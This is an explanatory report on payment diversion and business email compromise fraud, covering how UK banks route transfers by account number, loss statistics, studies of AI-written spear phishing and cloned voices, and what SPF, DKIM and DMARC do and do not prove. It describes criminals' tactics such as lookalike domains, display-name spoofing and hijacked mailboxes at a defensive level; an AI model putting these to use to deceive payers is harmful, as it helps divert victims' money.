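# Verifying who you are paying when AI can forge any message

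## How a payment ends up in the wrong account

In payment diversion fraud, a criminal tricks a payer into sending money owed to someone else to an account the criminal controls. Typically, a business about to pay a supplier receives an email, apparently from that supplier, giving new bank details. This is called invoice and mandate fraud in UK statistics. The FBI counts it under business email compromise (BEC), a wider category that covers any fraud using hijacked or imitated business email to obtain a transfer. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* gives BEC losses of about $3 billion for the year, based on complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center.

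This fraud is older than generative AI, but a forger used to need fluent prose, some knowledge of the supplier's habits and, if the payer phoned, a plausible voice. AI systems can now supply much of that. Will Lyne, who heads economic and cybercrime work at London's Metropolitan Police, says in Professional Security's *Fraud questions for London* that AI increases the scale and sophistication of fraud. But a convincing message only gets the payer to enter an account number. The money goes to the wrong account because of how the banks then handle that number.

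### Numbers, not names

A bank transfer is a push payment, meaning the payer tells its own bank to send the money. According to RBS's *Faster Payments and CHAPS*, a UK business customer must supply the payee's sort code (six digits that identify the bank holding the account), account number and account name. The payer adds the amount and usually a short reference, such as an invoice number.

UK banks have traditionally used the sort code and account number to direct payments. Everyday UK transfers go through Faster Payments, a system run by Pay.UK. Pay.UK's *Faster Payments System Principles* (2026) requires the sender to give the payee's name as well, but the system relies on the customer to have checked the sort code and account number. Pay.UK expects the receiving bank to check at least that the account exists and can accept money. Since 2020, a separate check has let many payers compare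 the payee's name with the account before they send money.

In January 2012, Tidal Energy owed its supplier Designcraft £217,781.57. A fraudster impersonated Designcraft and gave Tidal false bank details. Tidal filled in a form for CHAPS, the UK system for urgent and usually large same-day transfers, and wrote Designcraft's correct name beside the sort code and account number of an unrelated company, Childfreedom. Childfreedom's bank, Barclays, credited the account that afternoon. Tidal sued its own bank, Bank of Scotland, arguing that it had ordered a payment to Designcraft and the bank had not made one.

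The High Court's judgment in *Tidal Energy Ltd v Bank of Scotland Plc* (2013) quotes Neil Johnson, a manager in the bank's payments team. He explained that the standard message between banks required the amount, sort code and account number, but not the payee's name. Computers matched the numbers without human help, because CHAPS gave the receiving bank only an hour and a half to process a payment and Johnson thought it economically impossible to check every name in that time. The sending bank could not check the name because the receiving bank kept its customers' names confidential. Banks passed the name along to comply with international standards against money laundering and terrorist finance.

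Johnson added that when Bank of Scotland itself received a payment, staff looked at the name only if no account matched the numbers. If the account number had been made up, staff would have searched for "Designcraft", but because it belonged to a stranger's working account, the payment went through without anyone checking the name.

The High Court found for the bank, and in 2014 the Court of Appeal agreed by two judges to one. According to the barrister Paul O'Brien, writing in Hearsay, the Master of the Rolls thought a customer could have learned by asking that only the numbers counted. Lord Justice Floyd, dissenting, found no evidence of any material that would have told customers this. Alan Tyree, in *Banking practice, clearing house rules and a payment gone wrong*, criticises the majority on the same ground, because the form asked for the payee's name without warning that it would not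 count. Tyree argues that with a warning, Tidal might have double-checked the account and discovered the fraud.

Tyree also points out that banks used to compare names with numbers. Similarly, the High Court heard that in 2000 HSBC checked incoming CHAPS payments above £50,000 by hand. Banks therefore seem to rely on numbers more because it is fast and cheap than because it is technically necessary.

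Statute now supports that choice. Under *The Payment Services Regulations 2017* (2017), a UK bank has executed a payment correctly if it follows the "unique identifier", which banks take to mean the sort code and account number, whatever else the customer wrote on the order. American law has a similar rule. New York's version, published by the New York State Senate as *Misdescription of Beneficiary*, lets the payee's bank rely on the number if it does not know that the name and number refer to different people. But the warning that Tyree found missing matters in New York. If the money reaches someone with no right to it, a payer that is not a bank need not bear the loss unless its own bank proves that the payer had notice that the payment might be made by number even if the name did not match.

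### Why the money is hard to get back

Faster Payments works at any hour of any day. The receiving bank responds within seconds, and the sending bank tells customers who are online or on the phone the outcome within 15 seconds. The payee can usually use the money almost at once, though it can take up to two hours, according to Pay.UK's *How Faster Payments work*. A single payment can be up to £1 million, according to Pay.UK's *Transaction limits*, but each bank may set a lower limit.

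Once the sending bank has submitted the payment to the central system, nobody can revoke or recall it. If the receiving bank later finds fraud and still has the money, it can send a return, which *Faster Payments System Principles* describes as a new payment in the opposite direction. The banks normally settle with each other only three times each banking day, so a payee can spend the money before the sending bank has handed it over. Banks hold a small percentage of payments for investigation before submitting them.

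In a card payment, the payee collects the money through its own bank, which has accepted it as a merchant, so the buyer never enters a destination account. If the goods do not arrive, the buyer can ask the card issuer to reverse the charge through the card network's dispute procedure. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), from the trade body for British banks, describes fake sellers who persuade buyers to skip a platform's secure payment option and pay by bank transfer. Businesses usually pay large invoices by transfer already, so criminals do not need to persuade them to switch.

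### The £48,000 invoice

Suppose a firm owes a long-standing supplier £48,000, due on Friday. The firm's accounts system holds the supplier's bank details and a phone number for the supplier's accounts office. On Monday an email arrives under the name of the supplier's usual contact. The sender cites the right invoice, says the supplier has changed banks, and gives a new sort code and account number.

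A clerk replaces the supplier's old bank details with the new ones. On Friday the clerk enters the payment, a manager approves it, and the firm's bank sends it by Faster Payments. The receiving bank finds a working account with that number and accepts the payment. The firm's screen shows the invoice as paid. Within an hour the account holder, a stranger to both companies, has moved the money on in several smaller transfers. Nobody at the firm suspects anything until the supplier rings two weeks later to ask about its overdue invoice.

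The case is invented, but the pattern is ordinary. The Construction Industry Council's *Payment Diversion Fraud in the Construction Sector* warns builders about "suppliers" who say they have changed banks and want future payments in the new account. The fraud could fail at several moments:

| Moment | What happens | Who could stop it there |
|---|---|---|
| Before the email | Someone opens or lends the account that will receive the money | The receiving bank |
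| Monday, the email | The false request reaches the clerk | The supplier or the firm, by securing its email; the clerk, by doubting the message |
| Monday, the change | The clerk overwrites the supplier's bank details | The firm, by confirming the change with the supplier or asking for proof |
| Friday, the order | The clerk enters the name and numbers and the manager approves | The firm and its bank, by comparing the name with the account |
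| Friday, the release | The firm's bank submits the payment | The firm's bank, by holding it |
| Friday, the arrival | The receiving bank credits the account | The receiving bank, by blocking the money |
| The hour after | The account holder passes the money on | The receiving bank and the banks next in line, by freezing what remains |

The stranger's account is a mule account, an account, often in another person's name, that criminals use to receive and pass on stolen money. It keeps the thief's name off the transfer, and each further transfer gives investigators another bank to contact and another account holder to trace. Some mules know what they are doing, but others are victims, and several of the FBI's definitions of other crimes show how. In a romance fraud, the target may launder money for a supposed partner. In an employment fraud, a person who believes the job is real may move money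 as part of the work. In an overpayment fraud, the target receives a payment and is told to keep part of it and send on the rest. UK Finance says that intelligence shared by its members led to the disruption of 12,438 money mules in 2025.

A payer may have little time to recover money sent to the wrong account. Tidal Energy paid on a Tuesday and discovered the fraud the following Monday, when it rang its bank, Bank of Scotland, at about one o'clock. Bank of Scotland rang Barclays, which held the account, about five minutes later and twice more that afternoon. Barclays refused to stop the account without a court order, and by close of business the account holder had withdrawn £217,000.

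### Who really sent the email

The clerk's screen would look much the same whichever of several methods lay behind the message, though the methods leave different traces.

To imitate a supplier's address, the criminal sends the email from a system unconnected to the supplier's own and puts the supplier's name, or even its exact address, in the sender field. In *Business Email Compromise Tactics Used to Facilitate the Acquisition of Commodities*, the FBI describes criminals who spoof companies' email domains and use the display names of current or former employees.

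A lookalike domain is a real internet address that the criminal has registered and that differs from the supplier's by a character (such as "rn" in place of "m") or an ending. Replies go to the criminal, who can keep up a conversation for days. *Mandate fraud*, from the UK's national reporting service, Report Fraud, warns of emails with fake invoices attached, sent from addresses very similar to the genuine ones.

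A criminal who obtains the login of a supplier's employee can read the genuine invoices, learn what is due and when, and write from the supplier's real address, perhaps within an existing email thread. House buyers are targeted too. Professional Security reported a City of London Police warning about criminals who enter email chains between buyers, solicitors and estate agents, then pose as one of them and ask for the deposit or final payment. In March 2026, New Zealand's cyber security agency reported a spike in compromised business mailboxes (Own Your Online, *More businesses hit by email account compromises*, 2026).

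A criminal can also pose as the chief executive and tell someone in finance to make an urgent payment. Usually the company doesn't owe the money to anyone, so the employee has no supplier to ring, and the fraud is BEC but not payment diversion in the strict sense. Sources label these frauds differently. UK Finance counts "CEO fraud" separately from invoice and mandate fraud, *Mandate Fraud Advice* (2016) treats it as a form of mandate fraud, and the NCSC, the UK's cyber security agency, uses BEC and payment diversion fraud to mean the same thing in *Business email compromise*. The request need not come by email, and the FBI's definition of BEC now includes compromised phone numbers and virtual meeting applications.

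### Three questions for the payer

On Monday the clerk has an email that raises three questions, though the clerk may not notice them. Did the supplier send the request? Does the account belong to the supplier? Who bears the loss if either answer is wrong?

Proof that the supplier sent a request doesn't prove that the account in it belongs to the supplier. The two are easy to confuse because both are true in an honest change of bank details. But a supplier's employee who mistypes a digit sends a genuine request with someone else's account number in it, and a forged email that quoted the supplier's correct details would send the money to the right place. The sender's address doesn't prove that the supplier sent the request either, because someone else may have hijacked the mailbox.

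Who bears the loss depends on a legal distinction that has little to do with how good the forgery was. In unauthorised fraud, the account holder never approves the payment, as when a thief uses a stolen card or breaks into online banking. In authorised push payment (APP) fraud, the criminal deceives the account holder into ordering the transfer. The UK regulation on *notification and rectification of unauthorised or incorrectly executed payment transactions* covers, as its title indicates, payments that the customer did not authorise or the bank carried out wrongly. The £48,000 transfer is neither, because the manager approved it and the bank sent it to the account number on the order.

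The firm's bank must still make reasonable efforts to recover the money, and the receiving bank must cooperate. Separate refund rules, in force since October 2024, cover consumers, very small businesses and charities. A larger firm may find, as Tidal did, that its bank has done everything the law required. The supplier has received nothing and still wants its £48,000.

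## What payment diversion costs, and what the figures can show

Most of the public evidence on the cost of payment diversion comes from counts of reported losses, and each count leaves out different things. If the firm that lost £48,000 tells its bank, and the bank confirms the fraud, UK Finance includes the loss in its annual count. The FBI would count an American firm's loss if the firm complained to the bureau. If a firm told nobody, its loss would appear in neither count.

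### American complaints

The FBI gives three years of comparable figures for BEC. Dividing losses by complaints gives the average in the last column.

| Year | BEC complaints | Reported losses | Average per complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 21,489 | $2.95 billion | about $137,000 |
| 2024 | 21,442 | $2.77 billion | about $129,000 |
| 2025 | 24,768 | $3.05 billion | about $123,000 |

Over the two years losses rose by about 3%, less than consumer prices did, while complaints rose by 15%. The average loss therefore fell by a tenth. Perhaps criminals who can produce messages with little effort now also target smaller payers, or perhaps smaller victims have become more willing to complain. A few large cases can also move the average. In April 2025 a city government in Oregon reported a loss of over $6 million, about as much as fifty average losses combined.

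Reported losses to other frauds grew much faster. Losses to investment fraud nearly doubled, from $4.6 billion in 2023 to $8.6 billion in 2025, and BEC's share of all losses reported to the FBI's complaint center fell from about 24% to 15%.

BEC victims mostly lose their money through bank transfers. Wire transfers and ACH payments (the American system for batches of bank transfers) made up 86% of the payments they reported. That percentage is based on how often complainants named each method, not how much money they sent through it, but CyberScoop also reports that wire transfers made up the bulk of BEC fraud. Investment fraud victims, by contrast, mostly pay in cryptocurrency.

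The FBI relies on victims to report what happened. Its analysts review complaints, adjust losses and remove duplicates as far as they can, and may revise a case later. Each complaint gets only one crime type, and many seem to get none, because the types listed for 2025 add up to about 768,000 complaints out of just over a million received.

### British bank records

Banks report to UK Finance only confirmed cases in which a customer lost money. In 2025 they reported £41.3 million of invoice and mandate fraud, of which £28 million came from "non-personal" accounts, mainly held by businesses. The average business case was about £23,000, so the invented firm lost roughly twice the average.

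| Year | Invoice and mandate cases | Invoice and mandate losses | Of which non-personal | CEO fraud losses | All APP fraud losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 4,721 | £68.8m | £43.6m | £4.8m | £420.7m |
| 2021 | 4,330 | £56.7m | £36.8m | £12.7m | £583.2m |
| 2022 | 3,340 | £49.5m | £34.5m | £13.4m | £485.2m |
| 2023 | 3,110 | £50.3m | £35.0m | £11.6m | £459.7m |
| 2024 | 2,361 | £43.1m | £32.3m | £11.9m | £484.0m |
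| 2025 | 2,305 | £41.3m | £28.0m | £5.6m | £576.4m |

UK Finance describes the 2025 losses from invoice and mandate fraud, CEO fraud and impersonation as record lows. The number of CEO fraud cases (197) was a record low, but victims lost less money in 2020. In 2025, losses to criminals posing as police or bank staff fell by 18% to £55.5 million, and losses to other impersonators fell slightly to £36.9 million. But invoice and mandate losses on personal accounts, which include those of house buyers and people paying builders, rose by 24% to £13.3 million.

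Total APP losses rose by 19% to £576.4 million. UK Finance explains the difference by dividing APP fraud into two groups. Malicious redirection covers invoice and mandate fraud, CEO fraud and impersonation. In malicious payee fraud, the money goes to the person the victim meant to pay, but that person is a fraudster selling a fake investment or a car that does not exist. Redirection made up over half of APP losses in 2020 and just under a quarter in 2025. Malicious payee losses rose by 35% in 2025, to £437 million. Total APP losses reached £316 million in the first half of 2026, 22% more than a year earlier, according to Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026).

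Bank records have an advantage over complaints because the bank can see that the payment happened and how much it was. But a bank only learns that a payment was fraudulent if someone tells it or its own staff notice. UK Finance's totals also include only fraud on accounts at the members that send it data. The 2026 report lists 35 of them, which do not include Revolut and Wise, two large payment companies.

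The banks know even less about how each fraud began. UK Finance has a separate set of closed APP cases in which victims reported how the criminal first contacted them. Email's recorded share of the money lost fell from 12% in 2022 to 7% in 2025, but the share with no known origin rose from 4% to 24%, and some of those cases may also have started with an email.

### European totals

The European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank publish a joint report on payment fraud in the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). In its summary of the 2025 edition, the EBA (2025) puts total fraud at €4.2 billion for 2024, up from €3.5 billion in 2023. Losses on credit transfers, the European term for push payments, rose by 16% to €2.2 billion. Customers bore about 85% of those losses, mainly because criminals had tricked them into making the payment.

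Newer figures cover only the euro area. Fraud there rose 8% from a year earlier to €1.9 billion in the second half of 2025, and the value of fraudulent credit transfers rose about 15%, according to central bank figures in the Cyprus Mail (2026). Banks in the euro area had to start checking payees' names in October 2025, too late for any effect to appear in those figures.

These figures show little about forged invoices, because European regulators record whether a criminal manipulated the payer, not what story the criminal told. A changed bank account and a fake investment therefore fall into the same category. Payment Expert (2025) reports that manipulation accounted for more than half the value of fraudulent credit transfers in 2024. The average fraudulent transfer in the euro area was only about €1,800, which suggests that most cases are small consumer frauds. In Britain, invoice fraud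 fell while the APP total rose, and payment diversion could have fallen elsewhere in Europe without these figures showing it.

### How much of it involves AI

The FBI's report for 2025 was its first with a section on AI, according to Security Boulevard's *Cyber Fraud Cost Americans $17 Billion in 2025, AI Scams Make List* (2026), so there are no earlier figures to compare it with. The FBI counted 22,364 AI-related complaints with losses of $893 million, about 4% of all reported losses. Only 135 of these complaints involved BEC, with losses of $30.3 million, about 1% of the BEC total. They averaged about $224,000 each, nearly twice the average for all BEC complaints, but one or two large cases could explain the difference because there were so few.

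The FBI labels a complaint "AI Related" when the information in it refers to AI. The clerk who changed the supplier's bank details would have had no reason to mention AI, because the email was plausible and the clerk never saw how it was written. Victims are probably more likely to mention AI after a cloned voice or a fake video call, because the real person can later deny having been on the call. The label can also include fraud that involved no AI, since someone who lost money in a bogus "AI trading" scheme might well mention it anyway. This is more likely to inflate the figure for investment fraud than the one for BEC.

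The FBI concludes that many victims do not realise how far AI may be involved, because investment complaints mentioning AI came to $632 million while all investment fraud came to over $8 billion. The gap alone doesn't show this, since it would be the same if the other criminals had used no AI. The stronger reason to expect an undercount is that the victim of a written fraud sees only the finished message. Bank data do not help, because UK Finance sorts frauds by story, payment method and channel, with no category for AI. The 1% is best read as a rough minimum.

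Even a perfect count of the frauds that used AI would not show how much AI added to losses. Some criminals who used a chatbot to write their emails would otherwise have written them by hand and stolen the same money. Measuring what AI added would require knowing what losses would have been without it.

### Why losses have not followed forgery

British invoice and mandate losses fell after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and American BEC losses stayed roughly flat, though one would expect frauds that depend on forged correspondence to have grown.

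The British decline started earlier. Losses fell by £19 million between 2020 and 2022 and by only £8 million over the next three years. The slowdown might mean that AI has been helping criminals as defences improve, but the number of cases fell by another 31% over the same period, so the evidence for that is weak.

UK Finance credits the banks' spending on prevention and their campaigns to educate customers. It says these would work better against some frauds than others, because a name that does not match the account can stop a payer who means to pay a known supplier, whereas someone who believes in a fake investment is likely to carry on despite warnings. This fits the way the two groups have diverged. But UK Finance represents the banks, and in the same report it argues that technology and telecoms companies should pay more of the cost of fraud. It also does not separate the effect of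 name checks from that of other changes.

Criminals may also have moved to easier targets. Investment fraud has grown on both sides of the Atlantic, and *UK Fraud Cases Hit Record High* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that members of the fraud prevention body Cifas filed over 220,000 cases in the first half of 2026, the most for any first half, with account takeover and identity fraud driving the rise. A criminal who can take over an account does not need to fool its owner. But it is hard to tell whether these are the same criminals. The FBI says organised groups in Southeast Asia, using trafficked people as forced labour, run most cryptocurrency investment scams. Those groups may never have committed invoice fraud. And as invoice fraud fell, the money stolen through British online, mobile and telephone banking fell too, by 27% in 2025.

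In Ireland, 38% of fraud victims never report to their payment provider or any authority, according to the Central Bank of Ireland's *Payment fraud increases by 27% to reach €179 million in 2025* (2026). Companies may have extra reasons not to report, such as embarrassment in front of customers, though American companies also have a reason to report quickly to the FBI, which can sometimes get stolen money frozen. Underreporting lowers recorded losses, but it can make them fall over time only if it increases. If British invoice losses had really stayed at their 2020 level, the share that reached the statistics would have had to shrink by 40% in five years. Late discovery is also unlikely to explain the fall, because an unpaid supplier soon asks for its money, whereas victims of investment fraud can take years to realise what has happened.

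Companies that sell fraud protection often report much steeper growth. BioCatch, whose software tracks how people behave in online banking, writes in a foreword to UK Finance's report that scam attempts rose by 62% in 2025 at nine British financial institutions. This is consistent with the loss figures, because UK Finance leaves out attempts that cost the customer nothing, and BioCatch attributes the growth mainly to purchase, investment and romance scams. BioCatch also sees only its own clients and has products to sell. In surveys that vendors commission, managers who have suffered an attack may be keener to answer, and asking whether a company has "experienced" fraud does not measure how much money it lost.

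Some of the confusion comes from differing definitions, particularly between countries. Invoice, mandate and CEO fraud together cost British victims £46.9 million in 2025, or about $60 million. The FBI's total for business email compromise is around fifty times as large, though the American economy is only about eight times the size of the British one. Part of that gap may be real, but the FBI also takes complaints from abroad, covers every payment method and does not require a bank to confirm the loss. The two totals are therefore not comparable, and only the trend within each is informative.

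Definitions could distort the American trend as well. Since each complaint gets only one crime type, some forged invoices may be counted as phishing and spoofing, where reported losses rose from $19 million in 2023 to $216 million in 2025 even though complaints fell by more than a third. Even if that whole increase were BEC, the 2025 BEC total would be less than 7% higher.

Another possibility is that poor writing never held these criminals back. To steal the £48,000, someone had to know that the invoice existed and when it was due, and needed a bank account ready to receive the money, neither of which a chatbot provides by writing a perfect email.

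## What forged text, voices and video can do, and which clues remain

A perfect email removes many of the clues that staff have learned to look for, though it may not give a criminal the invoice or the bank account. Most of those clues come from advice about phishing, in which a message tricks the reader into clicking a link, giving up a password or otherwise helping the sender. AI affects some of these clues much more than others.

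| Clue | What AI changes |
|---|---|
| Bad spelling, grammar or phrasing | Models write fluently in many languages |
| A generic greeting, no knowledge of the reader | Software can research each reader and tailor the message for a few cents |
| Crude logos or a thin invoice | Software can produce a detailed, branded invoice |
| Urgency, threats or secrecy | The criminal can ask for a calmer tone, and a change of bank details needs no urgency anyway |
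| An unfamiliar voice | Software can copy a voice from a short recording |
| A strange sender address | Very little, because the criminal still needs an address to write from |

It is unclear how much people ever relied on these clues. NIST, the American standards agency, and Walmart tested 26 of them in simulated phishing emails sent to more than 50,000 Walmart employees. According to *Phish Out of Water* (Jacobs, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026), 7.2% clicked and 16.8% reported the email, and early survey results show no difference in clicking between types of clue. If that holds up, bad spelling may never have protected people as much as the advice assumed.

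### Emails tailored to the reader

Spear phishing is phishing aimed at a particular person, using details about their work or life. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) was an early test of whether AI could do this. The researchers recruited 101 people around universities, told them to expect targeted marketing, and sent each one an email. One group got ordinary spam, and another got an invitation to a research project, written by human experts for the whole group. For everyone else, software searched the web for information about each recipient, and the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote an individual message. In one of these groups, a person could then improve the message.

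*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test on 7,741 employees of a German university. Starting with only an email address, the software read the first five search results and wrote a message using models run on the researchers' own machines. For comparison, a phishing researcher spent seven minutes on each of 100 people.

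| Message | Clicked, Heiding and colleagues | Clicked, Czybik and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Generic, written by people | 12% | 4.1% |
| Generic, written by AI | – | 3.7% |
| Tailored, written by people | 54% | 24.2% |
| Tailored, written by AI | 54% | 10.0% |
| Tailored, written by AI with human help | 56% | – |

The 2024 study had only about 25 people in each group, so a result of 54% is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 35% to 73%. That range is too wide to show that AI matched human experts. The comparison was also uneven, because the experts wrote one email for their whole group while the software researched each person.

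Czybik and colleagues conclude that personalisation by AI nearly triples the click rate, but this probably overstates the effect. Most of the generic emails went to employees the researchers had found nothing about online, and those employees clicked less often than others who received the same emails. Among the roughly 600 people who had an online presence but got a generic email, about 7% clicked on the AI-written version and 5% on the human-written one. The click rate for emails personalised by AI was one and a half to two times as high as for this group.

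The university had warned its staff to expect a phishing exercise, which should have lowered the figures, but it had also switched off the spam filter for these emails. The models in both studies are much less capable than those available in late 2026, so the AI results probably understate what current models can do.

Each AI email cost about three cents. The software would have needed about 240 emails, costing about $7, to get the 24 clicks that the human researcher got in nearly 12 hours. Automated emails suit a criminal with thousands of possible victims, but one who has found a £48,000 invoice has only one clerk to fool and would do better to spend seven minutes on the email, as the researcher did.

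Tailoring can also backfire. In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) asked 180 American workers to judge emails that GPT-4o had written about their own jobs. With each added layer of detail, up to the name of a colleague and a shared project, the odds that people said they would click rose by 28%. But wrong or vague details made readers suspicious. The participants were answering a survey and knew the emails were fake, but the result still suggests why a hijacked mailbox is so useful to a criminal, who can read the real correspondence instead of guessing at details.

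None of these experiments asked anyone to pay. A click takes a second, whereas the £48,000 transfer needed a clerk to change a record and a manager to approve the payment four days later. Click rates therefore show how believable a message is, but not how often invoice fraud succeeds.

### A million emails in three days

Between 3 and 5 August 2026, criminals sent more than a million emails to companies, most of them American, according to Microsoft (2026). Each email appeared to come from an executive at the recipient's company, usually the chief executive, and told the accounts department to pay an invoice of nearly $50,000. The email included a detailed fake invoice from ServiceNow, a real software company that was not involved, followed by a fake "forwarded" conversation in which the executive and ServiceNow's president discussed the purchase.

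A criminal who forges an executive's request can also forge the invoice and conversation that seem to confirm it. A careful criminal will make all three consistent, so their consistency doesn't show that the request is real.

The criminals weren't very careful. One subject line read "ACH Parment". The forwarded messages lacked the headers of real ones, and the executive's account of who would send the invoice was inconsistent. The code behind the emails had the long explanatory comments and uniform structure typical of AI-written code, though Microsoft says this doesn't establish how much of the campaign AI produced. Microsoft does not report whether anyone paid.

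Microsoft (2026) counted about 10.7 million business email compromise (BEC) attacks in the first quarter of the year, mostly generic messages that took little effort. Staff who look for the old clues can still stop many of these.

### Whether training helps

Companies often try to teach staff those clues by sending simulated phishing emails and showing a training page to anyone who clicks. UC San Diego Health, a large American hospital system, tested this on 19,789 employees over eight months in 2023, using ten emails. It randomly assigned each employee to one of four kinds of training page or to a control group that saw only an error message.

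Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, found that training lowered the click rate by 1.7 percentage points on average. How recently people had completed their annual security course made no difference. The choice of email mattered far more, as only 1.8% of recipients clicked on a fake notice about their Outlook password, but 30.8% clicked on one about vacation policy. By the end of the study, 56% of employees had clicked at least once.

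One reason is that few people read the material. More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds. People who finished an interactive lesson were 19% less likely to click on a later email, but this may be because careful people are more likely to finish lessons. *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* (Rozema and Davis, 2025) studied 12,511 people at an American financial technology firm and found that training had no significant effect on clicking or reporting.

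Both studies tested whether people can learn to recognise a bad email. A firm can instead teach staff a rule that doesn't depend on recognising one, such as confirming every change of bank details. These results don't show whether such rules work.

### Cloned voices

A forger posing as the supplier's usual contact might phone the clerk instead of writing. Early synthetic voices had odd rhythms, a robotic tone and breaks between sounds, according to *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026), but recent systems have removed much of this.

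Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, used a commercial service to clone the voices of 220 people, each from two recorded answers. They played pairs of clips to 304 listeners, who did not know any of the voices were artificial, and asked whether the same person was speaking in both. When one clip was real and the other was its clone, listeners answered yes about 80% of the time. They rarely said yes to two different people with similar voices, so they weren't simply agreeing to everything. The clerk is in much the same position when answering the phone, wondering whether the caller is the usual contact but probably not whether the voice is artificial.

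Listeners who know that some voices are fake do only a little better than guessing. Barrington and colleagues asked another 300 people to label single clips, who correctly identified 60.8% of the clones and 67.4% of the real voices. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025) reports a British experiment in which 50 listeners labelled clones as human 58% of the time and real voices 62% of the time, a difference small enough to be chance.

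Knowing a speaker may not help people much in spotting a clone of that person's voice. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) reviews an experiment in which people heard a clone of a professor they knew and correctly recognised it only 37% of the time.

In the largest study, an online game with 1,768 players and 138 voice systems, players caught 71.2% of fakes, almost the same as in a 2021 version, but recognised only 64.1% of real voices, down from 72.7%. Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, conclude that people have become more suspicious of all recordings. The players chose to take part and knew that about half the clips were fake, so the clerk would probably be less suspicious. But if the finding carries over to phone calls, genuine suppliers will increasingly have to persuade people that they are real.

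### Impersonation on live calls

In early 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message about a secret transaction, apparently from the firm's chief financial officer. The employee suspected phishing, but then joined a video call with people who looked and sounded like the finance chief and other colleagues, and made 15 transfers totalling about HK$200 million ($25 million). Hong Kong police said everyone else on the call was fake and the criminals had probably prepared the footage in advance.

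The employee had noticed the right clue but dismissed it because of the call. The criminals had arranged the call too, so it was no more reliable than the message.

In November 2026, American prosecutors announced charges against three men accused of using AI to pose as executives and obtain about $129 million from companies between 2024 and 2026. Court documents describe callers who imitated a chief executive's voice or image and asked employees to help with a confidential transaction, according to *CEO-spoofing scammers indicted for using AI* (Greig, 2026). The alleged victims include a Missouri hospital that lost nearly $5 million and a British technology company that lost $11.5 million. In *A fake CEO, then a fake lawyer* (Heaton, 2026), the fraud continues with a call from someone posing as the company's solicitor, who tries to keep the employee from checking with anyone else.

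No court has convicted the men on these charges, and lawyers for one of them deny the allegations. If prosecutors are right, the scheme took an average of more than $40 million a year. That exceeds the $30.3 million in AI-related BEC losses that the FBI counted for all of 2025, which supports treating the FBI's figure as a minimum.

### What email authentication proves

Unlike a reader, software can check whether an email came from the internet domain it names. Every email carries two sender addresses. The reader sees the one in the "From" line, and mail servers use the other, the envelope address, to return undeliverable mail. The sender fills in both, and email's original design includes no check on either.

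Three later standards add checks, using records that a domain's owner publishes in the domain name system, the internet's public directory:

1. SPF (Sender Policy Framework) lets the owner list the servers that may send its mail. The receiving server looks up the domain in the envelope address and checks that the message came from a listed server. SPF ignores the From line, so a criminal can pass by using a domain of their own in the envelope and the supplier's in the From line.
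2. DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail) adds a cryptographic signature. The sending server signs the message with a private key, and the receiving server checks it against a public key that the domain's owner has published. A valid signature proves that someone with that domain's key signed the message and that nobody has since altered the signed parts. But the signature can belong to any domain, including the criminal's.
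3. DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance) connects these checks to what the reader sees. The domain in the From line must match one that passed SPF or DKIM. The owner also publishes an instruction for messages that fail, which can be to deliver them anyway, quarantine them or reject them.

If the supplier tells other systems to reject failures, and the firm's mail system complies, a criminal can no longer put the supplier's exact address in the From line and send the email from elsewhere. The other methods still work:

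| Method | DMARC result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier's exact address, sent from elsewhere | Fails | No check that passes matches the supplier's domain |
| Supplier's name shown over an unrelated address | Can pass | DMARC ignores the displayed name |
| Lookalike domain | Can pass | The criminal owns the domain and publishes valid records for it |
| Hijacked mailbox | Passes | The supplier's own system sends the message |

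The criminals sent the August emails through several commercial email services, with the executive's name displayed over unrelated addresses. Replies went to a domain they had registered on 31 July, three days before the first emails. DMARC does not check the reply address either. A pass shows which domain the email came from, but the clerk still has to know whether that domain is the supplier's.

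Even that knowledge doesn't help against a message from a hijacked mailbox. Aviatrix, a cloud security company, describes another campaign from August 2026, in which fake pages relayed victims' passwords and one-time codes to Microsoft's real sign-in system, letting criminals into the victims' accounts. The intruders then looked for people who handled payments and collected their emails. Any message they sent from such an account would pass all three checks, because it would come from the supplier's real system.

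### Clues outside the text

The sender's domain can still help expose a lookalike address. The firm's software can compare the address with those the supplier has used before and look up when the domain was registered. A long-standing supplier rarely writes from a domain that is three days old. A criminal can register a lookalike domain months ahead, but it will still differ from the supplier's.

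An unusual login can expose a hijacked mailbox, but only the supplier and its email provider can see it, not the firm about to pay. The intruders Aviatrix describes also routed their sign-ins through home internet connections to make them look ordinary.

The change of bank details is the one clue that every version of the £48,000 fraud must contain, because the criminal needs the money to go to a new account. More convincing writing or a more convincing voice can't remove it, and the clerk needs no special skill to notice it. But honest suppliers change banks too, so the clue doesn't prove fraud.

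### Ten thousand requests

Suppose that companies receive 10,000 requests to change bank details, of which 100 are forged. A reviewer who reads them all catches 90% of the forgeries and wrongly flags 5% of the genuine requests. The reviewer raises 90 correct alarms and 495 false ones, so only about 15% of the alarms are correct. If *p* is the share of requests that are forged, *c* the catch rate and *f* the false alarm rate, the share of alarms that are correct is *pc* / (*pc* + (1 − *p*)*f*). When forgeries are rare, most alarms are false even if the reviewer is good.

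Now suppose that AI improves the forgeries and the catch rate falls to 20%.

| Catch rate | Forgeries caught | Forgeries missed | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90 | 10 | 495 | 15% |
| 20% | 20 | 80 | 495 | 4% |

The reviewer misses eight times as many forgeries, but the number of alarms falls only from 585 to 515. The work would feel much the same, so the reviewer might not notice the change until unpaid suppliers asked for their money.

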